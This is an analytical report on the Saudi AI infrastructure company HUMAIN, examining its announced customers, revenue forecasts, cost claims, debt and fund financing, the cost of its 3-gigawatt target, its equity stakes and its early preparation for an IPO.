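The first named customer was Luma AI, an AI video company. Amin told Reuters in November 2025 that Luma had contracted to buy all 100 megawatts of the first AMD and Cisco cluster (*AMD, Cisco, and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*). No other statement about a named customer is as firm, but this one comes from the seller. AMD did not mention Luma when it announced in August 2026 that its chips were live.

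Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, followed in July 2026. Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* (2026) reported that HUMAIN is to dedicate at least 50 megawatts to it from late 2027. That capacity could expand over five years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*. Most of HUMAIN's announcements set a maximum capacity rather than a minimum. The companies gave no price.

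In November 2025 AWS and HUMAIN planned to install up to 150,000 chips in their AI Zone in Riyadh. Amazon later announced at LEAP that the site would have up to 50 megawatts by 2028, enough for 25,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. Amazon's own chips may use less power than Nvidia's, but 50 megawatts would give 150,000 chips only a third of a kilowatt each, including cooling. Either the companies have cut the plan or the 50 megawatts is a first instalment. AWS is also spending $5.3 billion on ordinary cloud data centres in Saudi Arabia, due to open in December 2026, but that spending should not be counted as business for HUMAIN.

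Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 for up to 50 megawatts at Oxagon, the industrial city in the NEOM development on the Red Sea. The headline of Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) overstates how settled this is, since the article describes a "proposed framework" under which Nebius "would become" an anchor customer. Arab News reports that the site is due to start up in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027, but NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026), published seven weeks earlier, gave 2028 as the expected date for the first 100 megawatts. Of the phase's 360 megawatts, HUMAIN is developing only those 100 with DataVolt, the Saudi company behind the campus, so Nebius could take up to half of HUMAIN's part.

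The French developer Mistral (2026) valued its collaboration with HUMAIN in the hundreds of millions of euros, most of it apparently for building and selling models together. Mistral agreed only to "explore" using HUMAIN's data centres. HUMAIN will host the American developer Reflection AI's models, but a purchase of computing is still under discussion, according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). In October's Nvidia expansion, 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that HUMAIN did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

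| Customer or partner | Capacity | Planned start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW | Not clear | Announced as an agreement; terms not public |
| Together AI | 250 MW | First chips November 2026, the rest in 2027 | Announced as a partnership with shared revenue; terms not public |
| Luma AI | 100 MW | 2026 | Firm contract, according to Amin |
| Cohere | At least 50 MW | Late 2027 | Announced as an agreement; terms not public |
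| AWS | Up to 50 MW | By 2028 | Announced plan; terms not public |
| Unnamed US customer | 50 MW | From late 2026 | Not clear |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | From late 2027 | Preliminary framework |
| Mistral | None given | None given | Exploratory |
| Reflection AI | None given | None given | Model hosting agreed; computing purchase exploratory |

The capacities total about 1,050 megawatts, assuming the unnamed customer isn't one of the others. Some of these contracts must be firmer than the announcements suggest, since Amin told Martin that HUMAIN had borrowed against customer agreements that its lenders consider "bankable".

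A bigger concern for investors is where the customers get their money. HUMAIN put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026 and also owns part of Luma. Aramco's venture capital arm led Together AI's $800 million funding round in July, according to Middle East AI News (2026). Those three companies account for 850 of the 1,050 megawatts. These investments are not improper. Amin has been open about wanting HUMAIN's investments to bring work to Saudi data centres, and all three companies have other investors and real products. But some of what they pay HUMAIN may be money that HUMAIN or Aramco invested in them, so their payments are weaker evidence of what unrelated customers would pay. Cohere, Nebius and AWS are better evidence of outside demand, but together they account for at most 150 megawatts if Cohere takes only its minimum.

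Amin attributed much of the demand to "global hyperscalers". AWS is the only one with a stated quantity. HUMAIN also has a long-term collaboration with Microsoft, but TelecomTV does not give its size.

### Together AI's $5 billion

The largest revenue figure linked to HUMAIN is for its partnership with Together AI, a San Francisco company that runs openly available AI models for other businesses. Together AI announced at LEAP that the partnership, which includes a new 250-megawatt data centre, should yield "over $5 billion in gross annualized revenue in its first year", or more than $20 million per megawatt.

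This is far more than a landlord could charge. Foley & Lardner's *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* reports that TensorWave, an AI cloud company, has leased a Texas facility with 222 megawatts of power for about $6.5 billion over 15 years. That is about $2 million per megawatt per year, a rate at which 250 megawatts would earn less than $500 million a year. The remaining nine-tenths of the $5 billion would have to come from the chips and whatever Together AI sells on them.

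If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 250 megawatts can run 125,000 chips, close to the 120,000 that Techstrong.it reported. Earning $5 billion a year would then require $40,000 per chip. That is $4.57 an hour if customers use the chips day and night, or $5.71 for each hour of use if they use them 80% of the time.

| Chips in 250 MW | Needed per chip per year | Per hour at full use | Per hour at 80% use |
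|---|---|---|---|
| 125,000 (2 kW each) | $40,000 | $4.57 | $5.71 |
| 120,000 (as reported) | $41,700 | $4.76 | $5.95 |
| About 80,000 (3.1 kW each) | $62,200 | $7.10 | $8.88 |

The last row uses the ratio in HUMAIN's October plan with Nvidia, 84 megawatts for 27,000 chips. If Together AI's chips use as much power each, 120,000 of them will need more than 250 megawatts.

A price of $4.57 an hour is plausible for Blackwell chips, though $5.71 would be high for a customer signing up for several years. A recent set of contracts offers a rough comparison. The American provider QumulusAI signed deals worth $124 million for 1,280 Blackwell chips, or about $97,000 a chip, according to BTW Media's *QumulusAI signs $124m deals for 1,280 Blackwell GPUs*. Assuming constant use, that would be $5.53 an hour over two years or $3.69 over three. Together AI could earn more than the rental price by selling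 AI models' answers, charged by the amount of text, instead of hours on a chip, but it would then also have to find enough buyers.

The $5 billion is also an annualized figure, which companies usually get by scaling one good month or quarter up to a year. HUMAIN planned to deliver 7,000 chips by November 2026 and the rest during 2027. At $40,000 each, the first 7,000 would bring in $280 million a year. The partnership could therefore reach a rate of $5 billion a year in December 2027 and still have taken in much less than that over its first twelve months.

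Only part of the $5 billion would go to HUMAIN. According to Techstrong.it, Together AI will use HUMAIN's chips and pay HUMAIN part of the resulting revenue. HUMAIN's percentage is not public. Together AI would probably book the full amount, because it sells the service and deals with the customers, and HUMAIN would book only its share. Under accounting rules, the company that controls the service before the customer gets it books the full amount, so HUMAIN could do so instead if the contract gave it that control.

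HUMAIN's share of the partnership's revenue can't be very small if the company is to make money. Buying 120,000 chips at $29,000 each, the price implied by the estimated value of HUMAIN's export allowance, would cost about $3.5 billion. A building like the one MIS has contracted for would add $2.3 billion. To recover that $5.8 billion in five years, HUMAIN would need almost $1.2 billion a year, or 23% of the partnership's revenue, before paying for electricity, staff, networking or interest.

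Together AI's valuation is another reason to treat the forecast carefully. Investors valued the whole company at $8.3 billion in July 2026. Two months later, it expected one new site to produce $5 billion of revenue in a year, equal to 60% of that valuation. Either the July investors underpaid or they would have given the forecast little weight.

HUMAIN has not published revenue or profit figures. The nearest substitutes are its customers' forecasts and its contractor's filings, but neither shows what HUMAIN earns.

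### Is it 30% cheaper?

Amin told Martin that computing in HUMAIN's data centres costs customers about 30% less than elsewhere in the world. Saudi Arabia had already cited the same figure in 2025, before HUMAIN opened a data centre. HUMAIN has not published prices that would let anyone check the figure.

Electricity is too small a part of the cost for cheap energy, the usual explanation, to be enough. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays, a chip that needs 2 kilowatts would use 16 cents of electricity an hour. The building costs more, at about 45 cents per chip per hour under TensorWave's lease, again assuming 2 kilowatts per chip. If HUMAIN got its electricity and buildings free, it would save around 61 cents per chip per hour, or 13% of $4.57. Most of the rest goes on chips, which HUMAIN buys from the same American companies as everyone else.

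HUMAIN could still offer customers a 30% discount if it accepted lower profits than its competitors or got cheaper capital from the state. Shareholders might be unhappy with either, because lower profits would reduce their returns and a listing is supposed to replace state support.

The discount is also hard to reconcile with the Together AI forecast. At 30% below the three-year QumulusAI price, or $2.58 an hour, 125,000 chips in constant use would bring in $2.8 billion a year. The two claims can both be true if HUMAIN gives the discount to Together AI, which then charges its own customers full price.

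### The Iran war

In early March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and warned that repairs would take a long time. According to Hancock, these were the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major American technology company's data centres.

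Six months later, Amin told Martin that HUMAIN had seen no slowdown in demand from AI companies. He said HUMAIN was "hardening" its sites, which are spread across Saudi Arabia, and that the country was applying what Aramco had learned from protecting oil facilities. He did not say what the extra protection would cost.

The announcements mostly support him. Cohere, Mistral, Together AI, Reflection AI and Nebius all made theirs after the strikes, and Cohere's was for its first large deployment outside North America. AWS, the company that was hit, kept its December opening date in Saudi Arabia.

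Most of the customers that signed in 2026 won't depend on a Saudi data centre until late 2027 or later, and several can still withdraw, so signing carried little risk even if the war worried them. Companies that decided against the Gulf because of the war would not have announced it. Cancelled bookings, higher insurance premiums or customers demanding the right to leave if fighting resumes would be better evidence of the war's effect, but no such information is public for HUMAIN. The clearest reduction in any customer's plans is Amazon's apparent move from 150,000 chips to 50 megawatts, which neither company has linked to the war.

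## 2026: how HUMAIN raises money and where it spends it

By November 2026, HUMAIN had raised or was reportedly planning to raise about $12 billion from lenders and investors, on top of the $2.6 billion in cash that Aramco agreed to put in during the year. Most of the $12 billion was still only planned. The only signed loans with published amounts totaled at most $667 million and came from a Saudi state fund. HUMAIN also spent money on other companies during the year, including $3 billion on a stake in xAI.

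### Where the money comes from

HUMAIN's largest private funding deal dates from 28 October 2025, the day Amin said the company must be listed. AirTrunk, which Blackstone owns together with Canada's largest pension investor, agreed to finance, build and run data centres across Saudi Arabia with HUMAIN. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) put the initial investment at about $3 billion. Amin said the effort would probably grow and might bring in other firms, such as the asset manager BlackRock. The split of the $3 billion between AirTrunk, HUMAIN and banks is not public. HUMAIN has been paying roughly $10 million per megawatt for buildings, so $3 billion would cover about 300 megawatts, excluding chips.

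American investors may also help HUMAIN keep getting American chips. Mohammed Soliman, who follows AI infrastructure at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Hancock that outside capital is a way for HUMAIN to stay close to the United States and keep its access to those chips. That is plausible, but the US government has not published a rule linking HUMAIN's chip allowance to who invests in it.

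In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, HUMAIN and the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, announced a financing framework of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 megawatts of data centres. Infra (2026) described the terms as non-binding. The Arab News headline *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026) was therefore premature, though the article included this detail.

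The first binding part came on 8 November 2026, when the two signed a pair of loan facilities, which let HUMAIN borrow as needed up to a limit. According to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026), one provides up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million) for graphics processing units that would use about 25 megawatts. The other provides up to 1.4 billion riyals ($373 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, enough for data centres of up to 1 gigawatt. Together they total a little over half the January amount. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that the interest rate, the repayment period and the amount HUMAIN has drawn so far are undisclosed.

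The chip loan comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, probably well short of the cost of the equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the computers for an AI data centre cost $30 million per megawatt. If HUMAIN pays a similar price, Infra is lending about 40% of it and HUMAIN has to cover the rest.

The grid loan pays for grid connections, which HUMAIN needs well before it has tenants. The Ministry of Energy has committed 16 gigawatts to HUMAIN, but a building can't use that power without a connection. Alvarez & Marsal's *Financing Saudi Arabia’s Data Center Build-Out* (2026) names grid connection as the main constraint on construction in the country. The Saudi communications ministry advertises a wait of up to 30 months for a full-scale connection, so a site that applies at the end of 2026 might not have one until mid-2029, around the time HUMAIN hopes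 to list. HUMAIN risks paying interest on a gigawatt of connections while it has tenants for only a tenth of that capacity.

In May 2026, HUMAIN hired Goldman Sachs to advise on a much larger financing package, two unnamed sources told Maccioni of Reuters. The package could be worth at least 20 billion riyals ($5.33 billion) and would help pay for data centres and chips with a capacity of 2 gigawatts, at least some of it around Riyadh. Both companies declined to comment. Hiring an adviser does not commit any lender to the deal. At $2.7 million per megawatt, 20 billion riyals would cover only about a quarter of the cost of the buildings alone. If the sources are right about both numbers, either the package is a first instalment or HUMAIN expects its partners and customers to pay for most of the project.

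The last of the four plans is a data-centre fund. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported, also from unnamed sources, that HUMAIN wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion for it from Saudi and foreign investors. According to Middle East AI News (2026), which relays the report, the fund could raise both debt and equity and would be managed by BSF Capital, an investment bank in Riyadh. BSF Capital could approach investors only after the Capital Market Authority approved the fund, which was expected to take two to three months. Amin had confirmed that a fund was coming but had not given its size.

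The money would help finance the 250 megawatts of capacity that the contractor MIS is building for HUMAIN, with room to expand towards 1 gigawatt. MIS's contract is worth $2.34 billion, so the fund would cover construction and leave very little for chips. Investing in such a fund would be more like buying property than buying shares in an AI company, which may suit pension funds that want steady rent.

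| Source | Instrument | Amount | Purpose and capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirTrunk and Blackstone | Development partnership | About $3 billion to start | Data centres; capacity not public | Announced October 2025; terms not public |
| Infra, chips | Loan facility | Up to $293 million | Processors using about 25 MW | Signed November 2026 |
| Infra, power | Loan facility | Up to $373 million | Grid works for up to 1 GW | Signed November 2026 |
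| Infra, rest of the framework | Proposed financing | Up to $533 million | Part of a plan for up to 250 MW | Non-binding |
| Package advised by Goldman Sachs | Not public | At least $5.33 billion | Data centres and chips, 2 GW | Reported from unnamed sources |
| BSF Capital fund | Fund with debt and equity | $2.5 billion to start | 250 MW, possibly rising to 1 GW | Size reported from unnamed sources |

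The amounts total just over $12 billion, but some of the money may be counted more than once. Infra's framework and the BSF Capital fund both concern 250 megawatts, and either could be for the building MIS has under contract. In January, Infra and HUMAIN also agreed to explore an investment platform that large investors could join, which sounds much like the fund Bloomberg described eight months later. The package advised by Goldman Sachs could include parts of the others. HUMAIN's joint venture with the telecoms company stc is another project that starts at 250 megawatts.

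Much of this money would also be more dependent on the state than it appears. A loan from Infra somewhat reduces HUMAIN's need for money from PIF, but Infra is also a state fund.

### Borrowing against a customer's contract

Amin told Martin that HUMAIN's offtake agreements had helped it raise debt faster, but he did not name the lenders or the amounts. Lenders give more weight to the contract than to the building when they make loans of this kind.

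Suppose a project costs $1 billion, and a customer signs a seven-year contract that will leave $200 million a year after running costs. The lender wants a margin for error, so it requires this cash to be at least 1.3 times the yearly loan payment, which limits the payment to $154 million. At 8% interest, seven years of those payments will repay a loan of about $800 million, so the project's owners have to supply only the other $200 million.

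With a four-year contract at the same price, the lender would offer only about $510 million, because it can't count on income after the fourth year, and the owners would have to put in the other $490 million. This is why Alvarez & Marsal advise developers to get contracts of at least seven years, and to sign a customer for 60% to 80% of the opening capacity before they go to a bank. The customer should be a state-linked body or a company with a good credit rating.

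Suppose the customer leaves after three years. The project still owes about $510 million. A well-drafted contract gives the lender several protections:

- A take-or-pay clause makes the customer pay for a minimum amount of capacity whether it uses it or not.
- Termination compensation is a sum the customer owes if it ends the contract early, ideally enough to clear the loan.
- Step-in rights let the lender take over the project and keep serving the customer if the developer fails.

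The value of the first two depends on the customer's ability to pay. If the customer goes bankrupt and its replacement pays only enough to leave the project $100 million a year, the project will fall $54 million short of its loan payments each year. The owners can cover the shortfall or let the lender take the asset. Some loans also let the lender claim against the parent company, but outsiders don't know whether HUMAIN's do. Nexithon Technologies argues that lenders are relying on HUMAIN's owners more than on its customers. That seems likely for Infra. Its published criteria require only half of a project's capacity to be under contract or "in advanced negotiation" when the loan closes, and a negotiation can fail.

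Chips make this harder because they lose value much faster than buildings. The investment research firm Bernstein assumed in June 2026 that servers and network equipment last four to six years, according to Wallstreetcn's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* (2026). Bernstein also calculated that a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips does 3.5 times as much computing as a rack of Blackwell chips, the generation HUMAIN has been installing. A lender that seized three-year-old Blackwell chips would have to sell them to buyers who could buy Rubin chips instead.

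A seven-year loan could therefore last longer than the chips it paid for. Lenders usually respond by asking for faster repayment or lending a smaller share of the price. Infra decided to put the chips and the grid works in separate loans, which makes sense because a substation will still be useful in 2046.

Long contracts also pay less. Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt of AI computing brings in $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, checked this against builders' disclosures and found such prices only in deals lasting three to six months. Contracts of five years or more paid about $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt a year. HUMAIN's partnership with Together AI is forecast to bring in $5 billion a year from 250 megawatts, which is equivalent to $20 billion per gigawatt. That is at the top of the range for long contracts. Short contracts would make it easier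 to reach, but a bank would value them less.

A data centre may make no profit at the bottom of that range. In June, Bernstein estimated annual depreciation at about $7.9 billion per gigawatt and electricity at $1.3 billion, assuming a fairly high power price. Revenue of $10 billion would leave $0.8 billion before interest, and first-year interest would be $2.3 billion if the owner had borrowed 70% of the $47 billion cost at 7%. At $20 billion of revenue, the same data centre would be very profitable. Bernstein has since cut its cost estimate, which would improve both results by a billion dollars or more, but the contract price still matters far more than anything HUMAIN is likely to save on Saudi electricity.

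HUMAIN is sometimes the customer in such an arrangement. It agreed to take 36 of the 44 megawatts at a site that DataVolt is building in eastern Riyadh. With that commitment, DataVolt expected to complete a financing of about $500 million, in which banks would cover around three-quarters of the project's cost, according to Alvarez & Marsal. HUMAIN gets capacity without borrowing for a building, but it presumably owes rent for years, even if its own customers leave. International accounting standards treat most long leases as liabilities, so anyone valuing HUMAIN should add its rent commitments to its loans.

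### What happened when CoreWeave listed

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, borrowed in the same way before it went public in March 2025. It financed its growth with loans secured on chips and customer contracts, including one of $2.3 billion in 2023 and another of about $7.5 billion in 2024. Blackstone, HUMAIN's partner, was a lead lender on both.

CoreWeave's prospectus showed revenue of $1.9 billion for 2024, more than eight times the year before, and about $8 billion of debt. Net interest of $361 million exceeded the company's operating profit of $324 million, and other charges brought its net loss to $863 million. Microsoft accounted for 62% of revenue, and this dependence on one customer worried investors, as it would a bank.

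The company had planned to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, but sold 37.5 million at $40 on Nasdaq. The offering raised $1.5 billion, less than a fifth of the company's debt. Investors were willing to buy shares in a heavily indebted owner of chips, but at a lower price than its bankers had hoped for, even though its revenue was growing fast and it had audited accounts.

HUMAIN could soon have similar interest costs. At 7%, the $5.33 billion package that Goldman Sachs is reportedly advising on would cost about $370 million a year, slightly more than CoreWeave paid in 2024. Having state owners should help HUMAIN borrow at a lower rate, and each percentage point less would save it $53 million a year. But CoreWeave already had the revenue to cover most of its interest when it listed, and HUMAIN has not yet published any revenue figures.

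### How much 3 gigawatts would cost

HUMAIN repeated its target of 3 gigawatts by 2030 when it signed the Infra loans, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). It has not published a budget, but industry estimates give a rough idea of the cost.

Bernstein estimated in October 2026 that a data centre costs $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, depending on the chips, as reported in 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Nvidia's Vera Rubin was the most expensive option. In June, Bernstein had put the cost of a Rubin data centre at about $47 billion, but it lowered the estimate after changing its assumptions about memory and storage. Because the estimate changed by billions of dollars in four months, it is a poor basis for a budget that runs to 2030. Huang gave a higher figure of about $50 billion, covering everything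 from the site to the cooling, in EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026).

*KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), an investor brochure from the Saudi communications ministry (MCIT), gives a national target of 3 gigawatts and $130 billion in capital spending by 2030, or about $43 billion per gigawatt. HUMAIN's own target is also 3 gigawatts, so either HUMAIN expects to account for nearly all of the national total or the two targets count different things.

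| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Cost of 3 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings only, at the price of HUMAIN's latest tender | $10 billion | $30 billion |
| Bernstein, October 2026 | $34.6–39.5 billion | $104–119 billion |
| MCIT | About $43 billion | $130 billion |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | $132 billion |
| Huang, October 2026 | About $50 billion | $150 billion |

The full-cost estimates are closer than they look because Bernstein and Epoch AI measure power differently. Bernstein counts all the power a site uses, including cooling, and in June it assumed that the racks of computers use about 78% of that total. Epoch AI counts only the servers' power. Using the 78% share to convert Bernstein's October range to Epoch AI's measure gives roughly $44 billion to $51 billion. HUMAIN has not said which measure its 3-gigawatt figure uses, and the difference could change the total cost by more than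 $25 billion.

Aramco's $2.6 billion and the $12 billion in the funding table total $14.6 billion. That is 14% of the lowest full-cost estimate and 10% of the highest, which leaves a gap of about $89 billion to $135 billion. The Infra loans and Aramco's cash are the only committed funds with published amounts. Together they come to less than $3.3 billion, or about 3% of the lowest estimate.

This overstates what HUMAIN still has to raise, because the total leaves out whatever PIF has contributed, any undisclosed loans, and spending by partners. AMD has promised to invest alongside HUMAIN, and AWS is to install its own equipment in Riyadh. Alvarez & Marsal also note that HUMAIN's long-term target includes capacity it will lease from other operators, as it is doing with DataVolt. HUMAIN can pay rent on that capacity over many years instead of raising the whole sum by 2030.

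The biggest uncertainty is who buys the chips. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates that a 100-megawatt construction contract at Al Sa'ad, HUMAIN's largest site, is worth $1 billion. At that rate, the buildings for 3 gigawatts would cost $30 billion, and the $14.6 billion would cover almost half. HUMAIN could provide only the buildings and let its tenants bring their own computers. It would then need far less money and wouldn't be left with ageing chips, but it would earn only rent, perhaps a tenth of the revenue it could get from selling computing in the same building. So far HUMAIN has been doing some of both, and it would be hard to value the company without knowing the proportions.

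Saudi banks couldn't comfortably lend the full amount. If they financed 70% of a $104 billion programme, the loans would equal about 8% of their current lending to the private sector, which Alvarez & Marsal put at 3.4 trillion riyals. Other Vision 2030 projects are seeking $100 billion to $150 billion from the same lenders. Alvarez & Marsal's own estimate for the country, up to $42 billion by 2030, looks much more manageable because it leaves out the computers.

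### HUMAIN's own investments

HUMAIN has been buying stakes in AI companies while looking for money to build data centres. In February 2026 it invested $3 billion in xAI, more than the cash it is due to receive from Aramco this year. At the prices Bernstein gave in October, $3 billion would have paid for about 80 megawatts of data centre capacity, including chips.

SpaceX then merged with xAI and went public, so HUMAIN's investment became a stake in a listed rocket and AI company. Amin told Martin the investment "was a home run". HUMAIN hasn't published how many shares it holds or what they are worth. PIF has disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX, but that figure may include shares held outside HUMAIN, so it doesn't establish the value of HUMAIN's investment. If HUMAIN did make a large gain, it could sell the shares or borrow against them to help fund construction, for which it is short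 of money.

Until HUMAIN sells the shares, they could make its profits hard to interpret. Under the international accounting standards that Saudi listed companies use, a company normally includes changes in the market value of a small shareholding in its profit, even if it sells nothing. It can choose to keep these changes out of profit, but it must make that choice when it first records the shares. HUMAIN's choice is not public.

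Suppose a company earns $200 million a year from data centres and owns $6 billion of another company's shares. If the share price falls by 20%, it reports a loss of $1 billion. If the price recovers the next year, it reports a profit of $1.4 billion. The data centres earned the same amount in both years, and none of the swing was cash. If the company listed after the second year, it would look very profitable to anyone who read only its net profit.

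Stakes in private companies, such as HUMAIN's in the video company Luma AI, are hard to value because they have no daily market price. The owner estimates their value, often from the price investors paid in the latest funding round. The estimate can stay the same for a year and then rise or fall sharply when the next round closes. Auditors check the estimates, but two honest accountants could reach quite different figures for the same start-up.

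HUMAIN plans to invest much more in other companies. Amin told Martin in September that it would launch a global venture capital fund by the end of 2026, possibly larger than the $10 billion first planned, with offices in the United States, Saudi Arabia, France and Britain. Martin attributes the larger ambitions to the early success of the xAI investment. One investment that did well within seven months is weak evidence of skill at picking companies, particularly in a year when investors were eager to buy AI shares.

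A separate vehicle, HUMAIN Limitless, will invest in and support AI companies in Saudi Arabia. Amin gave no size for it.

HUMAIN has not announced how it would split contributions to the $10 billion global fund between itself and outside investors. If outside investors supply most of the money, HUMAIN could earn fees for managing it and would bear only a small part of any loss. If HUMAIN supplies most of it, the fund will compete with the data centres for cash, and a 10% fall in the fund's value could cut a year's profit by $1 billion.

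Amin said the fund would back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to bring staff to the country. "We don't do passive investments," he said. The rule could bring HUMAIN customers it would not otherwise get. But the most sought-after start-ups can raise money without such conditions, so HUMAIN may have to pay more for stakes in them or settle for companies with fewer offers. Lenders may also give the resulting contracts less weight, because customers would be paying HUMAIN partly with money it had invested in them.

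## September 2026: the search for an IPO team

On Saturday 5 September 2026, two days after the LEAP conference closed in Riyadh, Tareq Amin wrote on LinkedIn that he was "looking for a few exceptional individuals" to help prepare HUMAIN for an IPO. The post was HUMAIN's first public step towards a listing since Amin set the target ten months earlier. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi's Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund* that HUMAIN left the conference with more than $15 billion in planned investments.

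### The LinkedIn post

Amin wanted people who had worked at leading management consultancies, understood finance and had prepared companies for IPOs. "This is not a conventional strategy role," he wrote, according to Sharikat Mubasher. Al-Eqtisadiah, which gives the fullest list of duties, reports that the team would have to understand complex businesses and accounts, test the company's strategy, build a convincing case for investors, and prepare HUMAIN's presentations to them.

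He gave no new timetable and no size for the offering. The coverage mentions no banks, and the reports that name an exchange rely on his October 2025 remarks. MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Prepares for Potential Dual Listing in Saudi Arabia and Nasdaq* adds that HUMAIN has not announced the start of official listing procedures.

Investors will ask the IPO team why one company should run so many businesses, and how much each earns or loses. HUMAIN builds data centres, rents out computing, develops an Arabic language model, sells software agents and plans a $10 billion venture capital fund. At LEAP it also launched the Horizon Ultra, a laptop that can run AI models without a cloud connection. A version with HUMAIN's own operating system is due in 2027. The team will need separate figures for each business so that investors can see, for example, whether data centre profits are offsetting losses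 on laptops.

Testing the strategy means asking the questions investors would ask, early enough for HUMAIN to change its plans. For instance, if the laptop business has no prospect of a profit by 2028, closing it in 2027 would be easier than defending it in a prospectus. Consultants are well suited to this work. The reports don't mention auditors or securities lawyers among the people Amin was looking for, which suggests that HUMAIN is working on its case to investors before preparing the formal documents.

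This is a very early step, since companies appoint banks and file a draft prospectus later. HUMAIN reportedly hired Goldman Sachs in May 2026, but for a financing package, not a share offering. Amin's three-to-four-year window opens in October 2028, 25 months after the post. Since going public commonly takes a year or more, HUMAIN could wait until the second half of 2027 to appoint banks and still list in October 2028. The search for an IPO team therefore fits the original target and is no evidence that HUMAIN has brought it forward.

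Companies much further along than HUMAIN can still postpone their IPOs. Mutlaq Al Ghowairi Contracting, a Saudi builder, had already decided to sell a 30% stake when it postponed its offering in June 2026.

### PIF wants its companies to need less money

Semafor linked the post to PIF's pressure on the companies it created to rely less on state funding "amid a cash squeeze and falling returns". Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal similarly told Hancock that the IPO was "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one". Monetization would mean PIF selling some of its own shares for cash, while funding discipline would mean HUMAIN selling new shares and asking PIF for less money. HUMAIN's choice between the two will be a good test of Davis's view.

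PIF's own results confirm that its returns have fallen, with the long-term average down to 5.8% a year. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030 includes bringing outside capital into some of its companies.

PIF has had trouble with expensive construction before. In August 2025 it disclosed an $8 billion writedown on its giga-projects, the vast developments that include NEOM, and it has been scaling them back. Hancock reports that the writedown reduced their share of PIF's assets from 8% to 6%. But $8 billion is less than 1% of a $900 billion fund, so growth in PIF's other assets probably accounts for much of that fall. The writedown didn't use up cash, but it was an admission that money already spent had bought less than PIF had hoped, which is a good reason to be stricter with the next company that seeks billions for construction.

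The cash squeeze is harder to judge, since neither Semafor nor Hancock gives a figure for it. The Saudi state can still borrow. In the week of LEAP it sold $3.25 billion of sukuk, bonds that comply with Islamic law, in its first foreign debt sale since the Iran war began. Investors placed orders for about $16.5 billion, five times the amount on offer. PIF and the government borrow separately, but such strong demand suggests that the state is choosing more carefully between projects rather than running out of lenders.

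An IPO in 2028 or 2029 would also come too late to relieve a cash shortage in 2026, whereas loans and the planned $2.5 billion data-centre fund might help in time. Amin set the listing target in October 2025, after the giga-project writedown but before the war and before PIF announced its new strategy. PIF's pressure explains why HUMAIN is looking for outside money in so many places at once, but not why it needs a stock market listing.

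### Permanent capital and cheaper debt

Davis also argued that a listing would make HUMAIN's borrowing cheaper, partly by giving lenders "a public credit story", a record they can follow from year to year. Shareholders' money also lowers borrowing costs, because shareholders take losses before lenders do. If lenders financed 70% of HUMAIN's construction, $3 billion from new shares would support another $7 billion of debt. At the prices Bernstein estimated in October, that $10 billion would pay for roughly 250 to 290 megawatts of data centres, including chips. HUMAIN's target for 2030 is at least ten times as much, so it would need to raise more money even after a very large IPO.

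A listing could help HUMAIN more by lowering its interest costs than by raising money from shares. On the lowest full-cost estimate, borrowing 70% of the cost of 3 gigawatts would mean $73 billion of debt, so a rate one percentage point lower would save about $730 million a year. It is unclear whether a listing would lower HUMAIN's rate by that much.

HUMAIN could also get some of the saving without selling shares, because a private company can publish audited accounts, obtain a credit rating and issue bonds. Lenders who expect the Saudi state to rescue HUMAIN in a crisis might even prefer that its owners keep all their shares.

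Davis's warning about listing in mid-construction still holds now that HUMAIN has raised its 2030 target to 3 gigawatts. If HUMAIN built at a steady pace to meet that target, it would have about 2.1 gigawatts by October 2029, around a third of what it plans for 2034. By then, the Nvidia chips that arrived in December 2025 would be almost four years old, and HUMAIN would have to start thinking about replacing them.

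Listing halfway through construction could mean selling a larger stake to raise the same money. If HUMAIN needed $3 billion and investors valued it at $12 billion before that investment, the new shareholders would get 20% of the enlarged company. If it waited until more of its data centres were earning money and investors valued it at $27 billion, they would get only 10% for the same $3 billion. But someone would have to pay for construction in the meantime, and PIF is trying to pay less.

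Alvarez & Marsal is optimistic that investors will come. Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, against around 50 in the UAE and the United States, and the firm calls this "a build-out waiting to be financed", according to Hancock. Low capacity shows there is room to build, but not that customers will use the new data centres. The firm also sells advice on raising capital, so it has an interest in the financing going ahead.

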